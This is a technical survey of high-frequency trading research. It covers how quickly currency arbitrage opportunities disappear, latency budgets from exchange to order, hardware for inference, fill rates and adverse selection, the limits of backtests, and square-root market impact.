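Foucault, Kozhan and Tham (2017), in *Toxic Arbitrage*, examined how arbitrage opportunities end. Their data cover every order and trade in dollar–euro, dollar–pound and pound–euro on a Reuters platform in 2003 and 2004. They found 172,044 opportunities, worth 0.6 to 0.7 basis points each on average. A quarter lasted less than half a second.

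About 48% of the arbitrage opportunities were "toxic," meaning that news had moved one exchange rate and the dealers in another pair had not yet adjusted their quotes. Such an opportunity ends when an arbitrageur trades at the outdated price or the dealer corrects it. Arbitrageurs acted first about two-thirds of the time. A slow trader can therefore lose the opportunity to another arbitrageur or to the dealer.

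After the platform introduced automated order entry in July 2003, the average opportunity became about 115 milliseconds shorter. Foucault and colleagues also found that spreads widened when arbitrageurs won more often, which is consistent with dealers charging for the risk of trading at outdated prices. Wider spreads lower the rate product, so faster arbitrage leaves the next trader less time and less profit.

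### All three legs have to fill

A trader normally sends the three orders together, each with a limit at the price that makes the loop profitable. If two fill and the third does not, the trader holds one currency and owes another. Reversing that position costs the amount the price has moved, which Fenn and colleagues put at about 1.5 to 2 basis points over a short interval.

Let g be the gain from a completed loop, L the loss from an incomplete one and p the share of attempts that succeed. The expected result is p × g − (1 − p) × L, and setting it to zero gives

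break-even p = L / (g + L)

If a success gains 1 basis point and a failure loses 1, half of all attempts must succeed. When the three legs fill independently, each with probability q, the loop succeeds with probability q³. Solving q³ = 0.5 gives q = 0.794, so each leg must fill about 79% of the time merely to break even. The requirement rises quickly when gains are smaller than losses:

| Gain if complete (basis points) | Loss if incomplete (basis points) | Loops that must succeed | Fill rate needed on each leg |
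|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 43% | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 79% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 75% | 91% |

In a simulation of yen loops, Fenn and colleagues found that about 80% of attempts had to succeed to break even when each failure cost 1.5 basis points, which meant each leg had to fill 93% of the time. If every order filled, trading €1 million at each opportunity would have made just under €400,000 in four weeks, before about €100,000 in fees. If opportunities shorter than a second filled only 80% of the time and longer ones always filled, the profit before fees fell to about €100,000, leaving nothing after fees.

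The figures for yen are less certain than those for the franc because the paper gives two counts of yen opportunities, 11,367 and 17,314. The 80% requirement fits a total profit of €400,000 divided among 11,367 opportunities. Dividing the same profit among 17,314 gives a smaller gain per loop and raises the requirement to about 87%. The conclusion that such trading is unattractive holds for both counts.

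The assumption of independent legs is also a simplification. If a faster rival takes all three prices, all three orders miss and the trader loses nothing. In a toxic opportunity, two of the prices may be easy to trade at while everyone competes for the outdated one. Two legs then fill almost every time, and the trader breaks even if the contested leg fills half the time, assuming a gain of 1 basis point when it fills and a loss of 1 basis point when it misses. Five equally fast traders would each win the contested price only 20% of the time, and Fenn and colleagues expected far more than five.

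*Execution Risk in High-Frequency Arbitrage* (2012) models what happens when many traders pursue the same arbitrage. Each additional arbitrageur makes it less certain that the others will complete their trades. Because of this risk, some opportunities can remain in the data even though many traders see them.

Delay lowers the fill rate. In October 2005, only 40% of opportunities lasted longer than a second. A trader whose orders took a second to arrive would have missed at least 60% of the loops, too many to break even at 1 basis point each way, even without competitors. If the EBS figure for 2009 is a guide, the same delay would by then have missed about 90%. Zhang's 147 milliseconds is shorter, but it covers only the calculation and not the time orders take to reach the market. Profits from the trades that arrive in time also have to cover losses from those that do not.

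### A model that expects to trade late

Hong and Klabjan build the delay into the model. It receives exchange rates at one time and trades at later rates that are not yet known, so it treats the outcome of each trade as uncertain. One graph neural network forecasts the rates from past rates and government bond yields. A second chooses how much of each currency to convert to achieve a high average gain relative to the variability of the gains.

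The second network can plan to spend only currency that the trader is forecast to have. A mathematical step adjusts the network's output so that, at forecast rates, planned inflows and outflows match in every currency except the trader's own. Hong and Klabjan prove that the adjusted output always satisfies the constraints. Actual rates differ from the forecasts, so the trader ends up with small unwanted holdings, which the simulation converts back a day later.

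Their data are daily closing rates for ten currencies from 1995 to 2024. They refitted both networks every quarter from the start of 2015, and the trading results begin in 2016. The benchmark is a linear program that receives the same forecasts but treats them as certain. These are the averages for traders based in dollars, euros and yen:

| | Linear program | Graph neural network |
|---|---|---|
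| Return per year | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| Volatility per year | 1.41% | 0.67% |
| Information ratio | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Largest fall from a peak | 1.6% | 0.9% |

The neural network's information ratio, here much like a Sharpe ratio, was 61.89% higher than the other method's, although its return was 22.73% lower. The ratio was higher because the network's trading was less risky. It spread its trades over more currency pairs and ended up with smaller unwanted holdings. Since both methods traded with the same delay and the same forecasts, the comparison shows the value of allowing for uncertainty in the rates, but not how much profit each additional second or day of delay would remove.

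The ratios in the table are evidently daily. Dividing annual return by annual volatility gives about 4.4 for the linear program and 7.1 for the neural network. A ratio of 7 sustained over nine years in one of the world's most heavily traded markets needs an explanation other than skill.

Trading costs could eliminate the strategy's profit. Hong and Klabjan remove the gap between buying and selling prices by averaging the rates in the two directions, and they deduct no other cost. They also assume unlimited borrowing at government bond rates and no market impact. Each day the strategy converts amounts that add up to one unit of the trader's own currency. An annual return of 4.8% over about 260 weekdays is therefore an average gain of 1.8 basis points on the money converted, and a cost of 1.8 basis points per conversion would cancel it. Converting euros to dollars at a large bank can cost much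 less, but the strategy also trades the Swedish krona, the Singapore dollar and other currencies whose spreads are usually wider.

The data may also contain arbitrages that never existed. If the closing rates of two pairs were recorded at slightly different times, a loop of trades through both could show a profit that nobody could have taken. Hong and Klabjan had to correct rates that were wrong by factors of up to 10,000 and remove a series that repeated for months. Smaller errors would be harder to find, and a model searching for inconsistent rates would tend to trade on them.

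Even with quarterly refitting, the information ratio over the preceding year dropped sharply in 2020, 2022 and 2024. Hong and Klabjan suggest the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the war in the Middle East as likely causes, since the training data contained nothing like them. The timing fits, but they do not test the explanation. Refitting can adapt the model to a shock only after some of the shock has happened.

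The test uses daily data, so the delay is about a day and the strategy is in effect a bet on forecasts. The first network's typical error is around 50 basis points, many times the size of the price gaps that Fenn and colleagues measured. The results therefore don't show whether a graph neural network could beat other traders to an arbitrage that lasts milliseconds.

### Races decided in microseconds

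The best measurements of such races come from stock markets. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from autumn 2015. Unlike ordinary order-book data, these messages include orders that arrived too late to trade and cancellations that arrived too late to withdraw an outdated quote, so they reveal the losers of each race as well as the winner.

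Each stock in the FTSE 100 index of large companies averaged about 537 races a day, roughly one a minute. The winner's most common margin over the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the losing one, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. Six firms accounted for 82% of wins and 87% of losses, so even the fastest firms lost often.

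An average race was worth only about £2, and about 20% of races showed a loss one second later. But races made up about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate from the London results that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide.

They list currency triangles among the trades that cause such races, and the same mechanism applies. When one exchange rate moves, everyone with a data feed can calculate the new product of the rates, and on a platform that handles orders one at a time, the first order to arrive gets the outdated price. The 5 to 10 microseconds are the winner's lead, not its full reaction time, but a 147-millisecond calculation is about 15,000 to 30,000 times as long as that lead. Against rivals as fast as those in London, a model that slow would get the outdated price only when no faster trader wanted it.

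These amounts do not apply to currencies. The $5 billion covers only shares, while currencies trade on several platforms and directly with banks, under different rules. The concentration of firms may also differ. Comparable estimates for currencies would need the trading platforms' records of failed orders, because quotes show that an opportunity disappeared but not how many traders tried to take it.

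## Where the time goes between a price change and an order

The model's calculation is only one part of the delay. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) divides the full cycle into four parts: the trader's decision time, the order's journey to the exchange, the exchange's processing and publication, and the data's journey back to the trader. A trading firm controls its decision time and can shorten the two journeys by moving its computers closer to the exchange.

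### The path, step by step

Deutsche Börse runs the Eurex derivatives exchange and the Xetra stock market. According to its *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), data take about 2 microseconds to reach a firm that keeps its servers in the exchange's data centre, an arrangement called co-location. Over other networks, the one-way trip takes at least 50 microseconds. The exchange equalises the co-location cables so that no connection has an advantage of more than 1.75 nanoseconds.

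The data arrive in a compact binary format, which software has to decode before it can update the firm's order book. In *Adapting the Actor Model of Concurrency for High-Frequency Trading*, Maciejewski (2026) timed these two steps on live futures data from the US exchange group CME. When one thread, a single sequence of instructions, did all the work, the median time for order-book updates was 0.8 to 1.1 microseconds. When one thread read the data and handed them to another, the median was about 7 microseconds. The test runs also differed in market activity and possibly in network settings, so the hand-off may not account for the whole difference.

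The system then computes the features and runs the model. A risk check, which the law requires in many markets, compares the proposed order with limits on price, size and total exposure. Finally, the system writes the order in the exchange's format and sends it.

The table combines published timings from different systems into a sample latency budget for a co-located server that runs a small neural network on a graphics processor (GPU). Entries marked "assumed" are plausible values, not published timings.

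| Step | Published range | Sample budget (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange to server | about 2 µs co-located, 50 µs or more otherwise | 2.0 |
| Decoding and order-book update | 0.8–1.1 µs on one thread, about 7 µs on two | 1.0 |
| Features | assumed | 0.2 |
| Inference | under 2 µs to 15.8 µs, by model and chip | 4.7 |
| Risk check | assumed | 0.3 |
| Order message and network card | assumed | 0.8 |
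| Server to exchange | about 2 µs co-located, 50 µs or more otherwise | 2.0 |
| Total | | 11.0 |

The total runs from when the exchange sends the data to when the order arrives. Within Deutsche Börse's system, the order then takes a median of about 12 microseconds to get from the network card to the matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers. All firms with the fastest type of connection face that delay.

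A latency budget should include the longest delay at which the strategy still makes money, as well as the system's total delay. A developer can estimate this limit by replaying recorded data with increasing delays until the strategy stops making money. If that happens at 15 microseconds, the sample system has 4 microseconds to spare.

Eleven microseconds is slow by the standards of the fastest firms. Deutsche Börse measures at least 2,787 nanoseconds between market data passing one point in its network and a resulting order passing another. About ten firms take less than 2,830 nanoseconds, so their own equipment adds less than 43 nanoseconds to the minimum. Some firms start sending an order before the whole data packet has arrived. If the rest of the packet is uninteresting, they redirect the partly sent order to an address where the exchange discards it.

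In the sample budget, inference alone takes about 100 times as long as those 43 nanoseconds. A machine-learning model can still be useful at that speed if it runs before the event. For example, it might set a trigger price in advance, so that a simple circuit only has to watch for a trade at that price and then buy.

### Queues and the slowest cases

If a message arrives while the system is still processing an earlier one, it has to wait. For one processor with random arrivals and random processing times, the average time from arrival to completion is

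average time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

With an average processing time of 2 microseconds, the service rate is 0.5 messages per microsecond. At 50% load, 0.25 messages arrive per microsecond, so the average time a message spends waiting and being processed is 1/(0.5 − 0.25), or 4 microseconds. At 90% load, it is 1/(0.5 − 0.45), or 20 microseconds. In this simple queue, the 99th percentile, the time that only the slowest 1% of messages exceed, is 4.6 times the average.

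| Load | Average time (µs) | 99th percentile (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 18 |
| 80% | 10 | 46 |
| 90% | 20 | 92 |
| 95% | 40 | 184 |

Market data arrive in clusters, which makes delays worse than the average load suggests. Shabashev (2026), in *Fine-Tuning an Order-Flow Foundation Model for Sub-Second Forecasting*, counted a median of 52 order-book events per second in Apple shares, but more than 28,000 in the busiest seconds. If 28,000 events were spread evenly over a second, a system that takes 2 microseconds per event would be busy less than 6% of the time. Delays arise because many events come within a few microseconds of each other. While events arrive faster than the system can process them, the queue keeps growing and the formula no longer applies.

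Maciejewski measured a related delay within single packets, which can contain many messages that the software decodes in order. In the two-thread system, each message waited 0.3 to 1 microsecond for every message ahead of it in the packet. For S&P 500 futures, the last message in a packet of 45 therefore waited about 25 microseconds.

Trade reports nearly always came after other messages in their packet. For futures on ten-year US Treasury notes, even the faster one-thread system took a median of 6.6 microseconds to process a trade report and 1.0 to process an order-book update. The 99th percentiles were 90.5 and 20.6 microseconds. A model that responds to trades would therefore get its most important input late.

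During a Federal Reserve announcement, the packet rate rose by a factor of 4.6 to 9.8 within a second, but the median processing time for packets with a single message rose by at most 0.4 microseconds. The processor hardly slowed down, so a burst adds delay mainly by making messages wait to be processed.

Queues also form at the exchange. Deutsche Börse's network can deliver about 8,000 orders per millisecond to its gateway, but the matching engine can start processing only about 300 in that time. At those rates, if a trader's system gets an order to the gateway 10 microseconds earlier in a burst, the order is about 80 places further forward in the queue and starts matching about 270 microseconds sooner.

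The slowest cases matter more than the average because bursts tend to come when prices move. Suppose a trader gains 0.1 basis points on each of 99 prompt orders but loses 12 on one order that arrives late during a price jump. The trader loses 2.1 basis points overall, despite a low average latency. A latency budget should therefore hold at the 99th percentile or higher. Adding up the 99th percentiles of the separate steps gives only a rough estimate, because the steps are not always slow at the same time, so the developer has to time the whole path during busy periods.

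A latency test can miss queueing delays if it waits for each reply before sending the next message, because a backlog never forms. The benchmark in *The World's Fastest Matching Engine Algorithm* (2026) instead sends messages on a fixed schedule and times each one from when it was due to be sent, so the measured latency includes any waiting.

### Smaller models and faster chips

Better software may save more time than a smaller model. *The Inference-Compute Frontier for Limit Order Book Prediction* (2026) compares how much calculation several models require with how fast they run. A model built with the CatBoost library required about 23 times as much calculation per prediction as another tree-based model but ran about 15 times faster, taking 0.28 milliseconds instead of 4.34. Both are far too slow for the 11-microsecond budget, so the choice of software matters even more under that limit.

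Quantisation saves time by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32. More of the model then fits into fast memory, and each multiplication needs less circuitry, but rounding can reduce accuracy. *FINN-GL* (2025) uses different precisions within one network and replaces a smooth mathematical function with one that changes in steps at set thresholds. It also notes that most papers on order-book prediction do not report how long their models take to run once deployed. Without that figure, a model's accuracy is weak evidence that it could trade at high speed.

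A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure for one task. In June 2024, STAC, a company that audits the speed of financial technology, tested an FPGA that took at least 13.9 nanoseconds from receiving the last data needed for a decision to starting a simulated order. This time covers little more than network input and output. In an October 2024 test, another FPGA system read recorded futures data and sent orders with minimal trading logic. It took 115 nanoseconds on average and 140 at the 99th percentile. At eight times the normal data rate, the average hardly changed, but the longest time rose from 164 to 402 nanoseconds.

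Running a neural network takes longer. STAC's inference benchmark uses three sizes of long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of network that carries information from one time step to the next. The two larger networks are about 6 and 200 times the size of the smallest. The FPGA figures below come from STAC's audit of a system by myrtle.ai. The GPU figures come from NVIDIA's *Achieving Single-Digit Microsecond Latency Inference for Capital Markets*, which describes a test of its GH200 chip. STAC posted the audited results of that test in October 2025.

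| 99th-percentile inference time (µs) | Smallest LSTM | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA | under 2 | under 3 | under 8 |
| GPU | 4.7 | 7.1 | 15.8 |

FPGA inference has become much faster since a 2023 STAC audit, in which an earlier myrtle.ai system took about 5 microseconds to run the smallest network. A GPU is slower for this task but easier to program, which may matter more to a firm that often changes its model.

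According to NVIDIA, the times from both its own test and recent FPGA tests exclude some calculations done before the new data arrive. Excluding them is reasonable in a quiet market, but in a burst of messages the next one may arrive before these calculations are finished. The benchmark also leaves out decoding, the risk check and the network.

Shrinking a model that is already small saves little time on a GPU. On another NVIDIA GPU, a network with 160,000 weights took 3.5 microseconds on average, including about 2.4 microseconds for signals between processors and reading the input. A network with about 100 times as many weights took 13.2 microseconds, less than four times as long. *FPGN* (2026) aims for inference in less than a microsecond on an FPGA by building the network directly from the chip's lookup tables, its basic logic elements.

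### Inference inside a network switch

Market data usually pass through a network switch on their way to a server. To run their model on the switch itself, Hong and colleagues also put the order book there. Their system, LOBIN, runs on Intel's Tofino, a switch chip that can execute small custom programs. LOBIN updates the book and makes a new prediction after each order message.

A switch processes each message in a fixed series of stages and cannot run ordinary loops. Each comparison uses a stage, and a program can access each memory register only once as the message passes through. These limits make it hard to process a large order that trades at several prices. LOBIN therefore applies the same calculation to every price level instead of searching for the right ones, and sends the message through the switch a second time to save the updated book. The constraints leave room for three price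 levels and the four shallow trees mentioned earlier.

LOBIN's latency was more than 10% lower than that of a benchmark based on Nasdaq's order-matching server. The benchmark covers order-book updates but not inference, so Hong and colleagues expect a larger advantage over a server that also runs a model. However, the benchmark comes from a 2017 paper and describes an exchange's matching server, not a trading firm's prediction server. A confidentiality agreement also prevented the researchers from publishing the switch's latency in microseconds. The result shows that inference in a switch is feasible and fast, but a firm could not use it to calculate how much time a switch would save.

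Because the small model is less accurate, Hong and colleagues tested a hybrid in which the switch uses its own prediction only if the model's confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise, it forwards the message to a server with a forest of 200 trees of unlimited depth. A higher threshold improves accuracy but sends more messages to the server, which raises average latency.

The best threshold depended on the stock. For Diamondback Energy, the switch could handle every message while raising the error rate by less than 3%. With the increase kept below 5%, it handled 48% of messages for the power company Exelon and only 28% for AstraZeneca. Across all three stocks, the switch handled about 45% of messages and 38% of the potential transaction value, with an average error-rate change of about 3%. These error-rate changes appear to be in percentage points.

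The experiment used one trading day, 30 January 2020, and did not simulate profits. An error rate three points higher could lose more money than the faster response gains, particularly if the extra errors occur in fast markets. The prototype also starts with the same volume at every price and would need changes to handle cancelled orders. In a real market its book would soon differ from the exchange's, and even a sound model would then receive wrong inputs.

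### When live inputs differ from the training data

A model learns from stored data that are usually complete and in order, but in live trading some messages arrive late or not at all. Exchanges commonly send each message over two lines, A and B, so that a firm that loses a packet on one can get it from the other. For Eurex futures, the slower copy leaves a median of about 1.7 microseconds after the faster one. If a firm loses both copies, its order book stays wrong until it gets the missing data or a fresh snapshot.

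Archived data may not show how late the data arrived. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) examines records from Polymarket, where people trade on the outcomes of events. Each record has the exchange's time and the time at which the researchers' system stored it. In the typical market, the median gap was 41.5 milliseconds, but the 99th percentile was 6.1 seconds. The delay came from the collecting system, not from Polymarket. A backtest that uses the exchange's times would give the model some data seconds before a live system with the same collector would receive them. Point-in-time storage, described earlier, avoids this if it dates each message by when it reached the model.

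Clock errors can have the same effect. If two machines' clocks differ by 10 microseconds, an order can appear to have left before the price change that caused it. A model trained on such records may learn to predict something that has already happened. Deutsche Börse offers firms one time signal accurate to about 50 nanoseconds and another accurate to 1 or 2 nanoseconds.

Shabashev found a larger error of this kind while training a model to predict cryptocurrency prices up to 30 seconds ahead. The error came from dating each event by adding up the gaps between events. The software had dropped some events but still counted their time, so the calculated clock was eventually wrong by about 2.25 seconds. In a one-second forecast, the model was therefore predicting prices from a period it had already seen. This made it look more skilful than it was until Shabashev used the exchange's original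 timestamps.

A mismatch can also arise when developers write one program for training and a faster one for live trading. Suppose both compute an average price over the past 30 seconds, but one gives each trade equal weight and the other samples the price once a second. The two averages agree in a quiet market but diverge in a burst of trades, so the live model receives a different input from the one the training program would have computed, just when the price is moving.

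Using the same code in both places avoids this problem, and Maciejewski's system does this for backtests and live trading. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) uses the same trading software and sets separate delays for new orders, cancellations and incoming data, because a single average would hide the differences between them. But shared code does not correct late data or inaccurate clocks. A developer can check for those by saving the inputs the live model received and comparing them with those reconstructed from the archive.

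### When accuracy is worth the wait

A more accurate model is worth using if it adds more profit per trade than the extra delay removes. Shabashev's results allow a rough calculation. For bitcoin prices 200 milliseconds ahead, forecasts from a 300-million-parameter model had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual price changes, compared with 0.39 for a much simpler tree-based model. When Shabashev tested the larger model's forecasts on a 200-millisecond period that began 200 milliseconds later, the correlation was 60% to 80% lower.

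If the correlation fell steadily over those 200 milliseconds, the larger model would lose its advantage after about 30 to 40 milliseconds of extra delay. The correlation fell faster at the start, so the advantage probably disappears sooner. Sending an order to a cryptocurrency exchange can also take more than 100 milliseconds, which uses up much of the forecast period whichever model the trader chooses. The predicted price changes were also smaller than the spread plus fees, so Shabashev suggests using the forecasts to time orders that a trader already intends to place, or to set a market maker's quotes.

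For slower strategies, accuracy matters more than speed. Suppose a model correctly predicts a rise of 20 basis points spread evenly over a trading day of six and a half hours. Yu and colleagues measured average delays of 187 seconds for language-model methods and 523 seconds for agents. With those delays, a trader would miss about 0.16 and 0.45 basis points of the rise, so a better forecast could easily make up for either. If the same rise took only five minutes, a trader using the language-model method would miss about 12.5 basis points, and one using the agent would miss all 20.

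Fu recommends that language-model agents keep research separate from order routing. The agent can then take several minutes to choose a position, while a simpler program follows the order book and places orders. This works only if the program also checks how old the agent's decision is and stops acting on it once the price has moved too far.

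## From a correct forecast to a profitable trade

An order can arrive in time, on a forecast that is usually right, and still lose money. Suppose a model predicts whether a share's mid-price will rise or fall by 1 basis point over the next few seconds, and is right 55% of the time. Its average gain before costs is

0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 1 = 0.10 basis points

If the share costs $50 and the spread is one cent, the spread is 2 basis points of the price. A trader who buys at the ask and later sells at the bid pays the whole spread, which turns an average gain of 0.1 basis points per trade into a loss of 1.9. A model that was right every time would still lose 1 basis point per trade, because it would gain only 1 before paying the spread.

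When all moves are the same size, the accuracy a trader needs is

break-even accuracy = (1 + cost / size of move) / 2

If a trade costs 2 basis points, a model that predicts moves of 20 basis points must be right 55% of the time to break even, and one that predicts moves of 4 basis points must be right 75% of the time. Real moves also vary in size, which accuracy doesn't measure. A model that correctly predicts nine moves of 1 basis point each but gets a single 10-basis-point move wrong is 90% accurate and loses money even before costs.

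### High scores and few complete trades

Briola, Bartolucci and Aste (2024), in *Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting*, tested whether good forecast scores lead to usable trades. They trained DeepLOB, a neural network for order-book data, on data from 2017, 2018 and 2019 for 15 Nasdaq stocks. The network predicted whether the mid-price would rise by at least a cent, fall by at least a cent or do neither over the next 10, 50 or 100 order-book updates.

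It did best on "large-tick" stocks, such as Bank of America and Pfizer, whose spread is nearly always the minimum of one cent. Accuracy on these exceeded 70%, and 90% when Briola and colleagues kept only the forecasts to which the network gave a high probability. They then turned the forecasts into trades. A forecast of a rise opens a purchase, which stays open until the network forecasts a fall, and the reverse for sales. They made a second list of trades from the actual price moves and measured the overlap:

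overlap = trades on both lists / trades on either list

For large-tick stocks, the overlap averaged only 0.10 for forecasts 10 updates ahead and 0.15 for forecasts 50 and 100 updates ahead. If the two lists are equally long, an overlap of 0.15 means that about 26% of the network's trades were correct.

Keeping only the most confident forecasts made this worse. For Pfizer at 50 updates, a 90% probability threshold raised the correlation between forecasts and outcomes from 0.38 to 0.74 but reduced the overlap from 0.15 to zero. The threshold had removed many of the forecasts needed to open or close a trade at the right time.

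The overlap does not measure profit because it leaves out costs and the size of each move. The spreads in the same data suggest that a profit would be hard to make. In 2019 Bank of America's spread averaged 1.05 cents on a price of $29.40, or about 3.6 basis points. A trader who buys at the ask, sees the mid-price rise by one cent as predicted and sells at the bid makes nothing, even before fees. Alphabet's spread averaged 55 cents, so the smallest move that counted as a rise would have covered less than a fiftieth of it.

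### Paying the spread or waiting

The original trading simulation for DeepLOB executed every trade at the mid-price without costs. The reasoning was that entering with a waiting limit order earns half the spread and exiting with a market order pays half, so the two cancel out. DeLise (2024), in *The Negative Drift of a Limit Order Fill*, objects that a waiting order fills more often when the forecast is wrong.

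When the 55% model forecasts 100 rises, the price rises 55 times and falls 45 times. A buy order waiting at the best bid fills every time the price falls, because sellers have to trade with it on the way down. When the price rises, the order fills only if somebody sells to it first. If this happens in 40% of the rises, or 22 times, the trader gains 1 basis point on 22 fills and loses 1 on 45, an average loss of 0.34 basis points per fill, ignoring the spread and fees. Only a third of the fills followed a correct forecast, though the model is as accurate as before. The trader would break even if the order filled in 82% of the rises.

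This tendency to trade just when the price is about to move the wrong way is a form of adverse selection. Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025), in *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*, measured it with real orders for Binance's bitcoin perpetual, a futures contract with no expiry date. For a week in February 2024, they kept a minimum-sized buy order at the best bid and a sell order at the best ask, without using any forecast. They cancelled an order only when the price moved away from it. Of 232,897 orders, 55% filled. The average return over five seconds was about −0.8 basis points, or −0.3 counting the 0.5 rebate that Binance pays its largest customers for each waiting order that fills.

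A limit order filled as little as 30% of the time when it joined a long queue and the opposite queue was short. It filled more than 90% of the time when its own queue was very short and the opposite queue was very long. A simple regression on the two queue sizes and their imbalance explained 95% of the variation in fill rates. But these predictable fills were hard to profit from, because the price usually moves against the order in the conditions where a fill is most likely.

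An order's place in the queue affects both its chance of filling and what happens after it fills. If a buy order at the front of a long queue fills, many shares or contracts behind it still have to trade before the price falls. An order at the back fills only when the queue is nearly empty, so the trade that fills it often moves the price too. With a long queue on the order's own side and a short one opposite, orders that filled from the front tenth of the queue had lost an average of 0.06 basis points one second after the fill, before the rebate, while those in the last quarter had lost 0.78. The front places go to whoever arrives first when a new best price forms, so latency matters for waiting orders too.

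Albers and colleagues used the data to calculate the results of some common strategies, assuming Binance's lowest fees:

| Strategy | Trades | Average return after fees (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trade at once in the direction of the imbalance | 18,927 | −1.96 |
| Wait on both sides of the book | 12,623 | −0.43 |
| Wait only on the side the imbalance favours | 8,851 | −0.47 |

Trading immediately with market orders earned about 1 basis point per round trip before fees, so the imbalance did predict prices. But fees were 1.5 basis points each way, which turned that gain into a loss of about 2 basis points, even assuming no delay. Using limit orders for both the buy and the sell, which textbooks often present as a way to earn the spread, lost almost 60% in a little over three days.

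Albers and colleagues see more promise in forecasting when the imbalance is misleading. A trader who expects the price to rise despite more volume on the ask side than on the bid side can place a buy order in the short bid queue, where it has a good chance of filling before the rise. Such forecasts require a much better model than one that follows the imbalance.

*Probabilistic Limit Order Book Forecasting with Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026) examines the options for a trader who has to sell bitcoin. Selling immediately meant paying the spread and gave a poor average result, but it carried the lowest risk of a very bad one. Posting a sell order at a fixed distance from the mid-price gave a better average result when the order filled. If it did not fill within 20 snapshots of the order book, the trader had to sell at whatever price was available. Forecasts may be more useful to this trader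 than to one who trades only to profit from them, because this trader has to pay some trading cost anyway.

### What replayed data leave out

The bitcoin test counts a waiting order as filled if the mid-price reaches it or if the queue at its price shrinks enough. Any replay, a backtest that runs a strategy against recorded order-book data, needs a similar assumption. Suppose a simulated order for 10 shares joins the queue behind 80, and another 40 shares join behind it. The data then show 30 shares cancelled and then 60 sold. If the cancelled shares were ahead of the simulated order, 50 remain ahead and the order fills completely. If they were behind it, 80 remain ahead and none of the order fills. A feed that lists every order separately would show where the cancelled shares were, but many feeds, including Binance's, give only the total at each price.

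Even complete data cannot show what other traders would have done if the simulated order had been in the market. Some might have cancelled their orders or joined a different queue. A simulated fill also takes shares that went to somebody else in the real market. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* adds its simulated fills to the day's recorded volume instead of replacing other traders' fills. The paper describes this as a mild assumption when the algorithm accounts for 4.5% of trading, but a strained one at 6.9%.

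The fill rates of other traders' orders do not solve the problem, because those traders choose when to place and cancel them. Albers and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 2% of these orders filled when the queues were balanced. The orders that Albers and colleagues placed themselves followed no forecast, and about half of them filled in the same conditions.

A backtest can at least include the fills that lose money. *Market Simulation under Adverse Selection* (2024) always fills an order when the price moves through it and applies a fill probability only in other cases. A simulation that draws all fills at random, independently of the price, leaves out some of these losing fills and makes waiting for a fill look too profitable.

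*Econometric models of limit-order executions* (2002) used records of real limit orders and found that hypothetical fills, whether derived from theory or from past trades, were "very poor proxies" for actual ones. Markets have become much faster since then, but a backtest still has to estimate how an order that was never placed would have been filled.

Results from paper trading on a test exchange can also differ from results with real money. Yu and colleagues ran four of their cryptocurrency methods both ways, and three earned less with real money, by as much as 6.38 percentage points. With real money, the gaps between intended and actual prices, and between intended and actual order values, were also much larger. Yu and colleagues call these larger gaps a plausible source of the shortfall, though four methods are too few to confirm it.

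### How size limits profit

The orders that Albers and colleagues sent were too small to move the price much. Large investors split a big order into many small ones, and researchers call the whole a metaorder. The square-root rule estimates how far the price has moved by the time the metaorder is complete:

impact ≈ constant × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

If a share has a daily volatility of 2% and the constant is 1, an order for 1% of the day's volume has an impact of 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%, or 20 basis points. An order four times as large has twice the impact. Earlier parts of an order trade at better prices than later ones, so if impact follows the same curve while the order is filling, the order's average cost is two-thirds of the final impact, or about 13 basis points for the 1% order.

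The best evidence for the square-root law comes from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) uses eight years of data on every liquid stock on the exchange, with identifiers that link orders to individual traders. It estimates the exponent instead of fixing it at 0.5. Across 2,299 stock samples, the estimates averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Simulated data with an exact square root gave the same average and nearly the same scatter, so the small differences between stocks may be only noise.

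Researchers usually have to guess which trades belong to the same larger order. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) did this for 178 days of trading in Apple shares and found that a square root described the relationship between order size and price impact better than a straight line. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) grouped trades into artificial orders and found the same square-root relationship for Eurostoxx futures and several Paris stocks. When it assigned the direction of each trade at random, the impact disappeared.

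The constant is much less certain than the exponent. Sato and Kanazawa found an average of 0.84 across stocks but 1.50 across individual traders. The Apple study estimated 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. In the example above, this range would put the final impact between 7 and 30 basis points, so a firm needs to estimate the constant from its own trades.

Researchers also disagree about why the rule holds. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) scrambled the identities of Tokyo traders and found the same impact for the artificial metaorders this created. This suggests that impact comes more from the mechanics of trading than from what a particular trader knows. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) disputes one derivation for assuming that a metaorder's average impact is about as large as the price's random movement. A trader can use the rule without knowing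 its cause, but knowing the cause would make it safer to extend the rule to new conditions.

Impact limits how much money a strategy can use. Suppose a model's trades gain 30 basis points each before costs, in a share with 2% volatility and $1 billion of daily trading. With a constant of 1, and impact on both the purchase and the later sale, the results are:

| Order size | Share of daily volume | Impact cost (basis points) | Net gain (basis points) | Profit per trade |
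|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.01% | 2.7 | 27.3 | $273 |
| $1 million | 0.1% | 8.4 | 21.6 | $2,160 |
| $5.6 million | 0.56% | 20.0 | 10.0 | $5,620 |
| $10 million | 1% | 26.7 | 3.3 | $3,330 |
| $20 million | 2% | 37.7 | −7.7 | −$15,400 |

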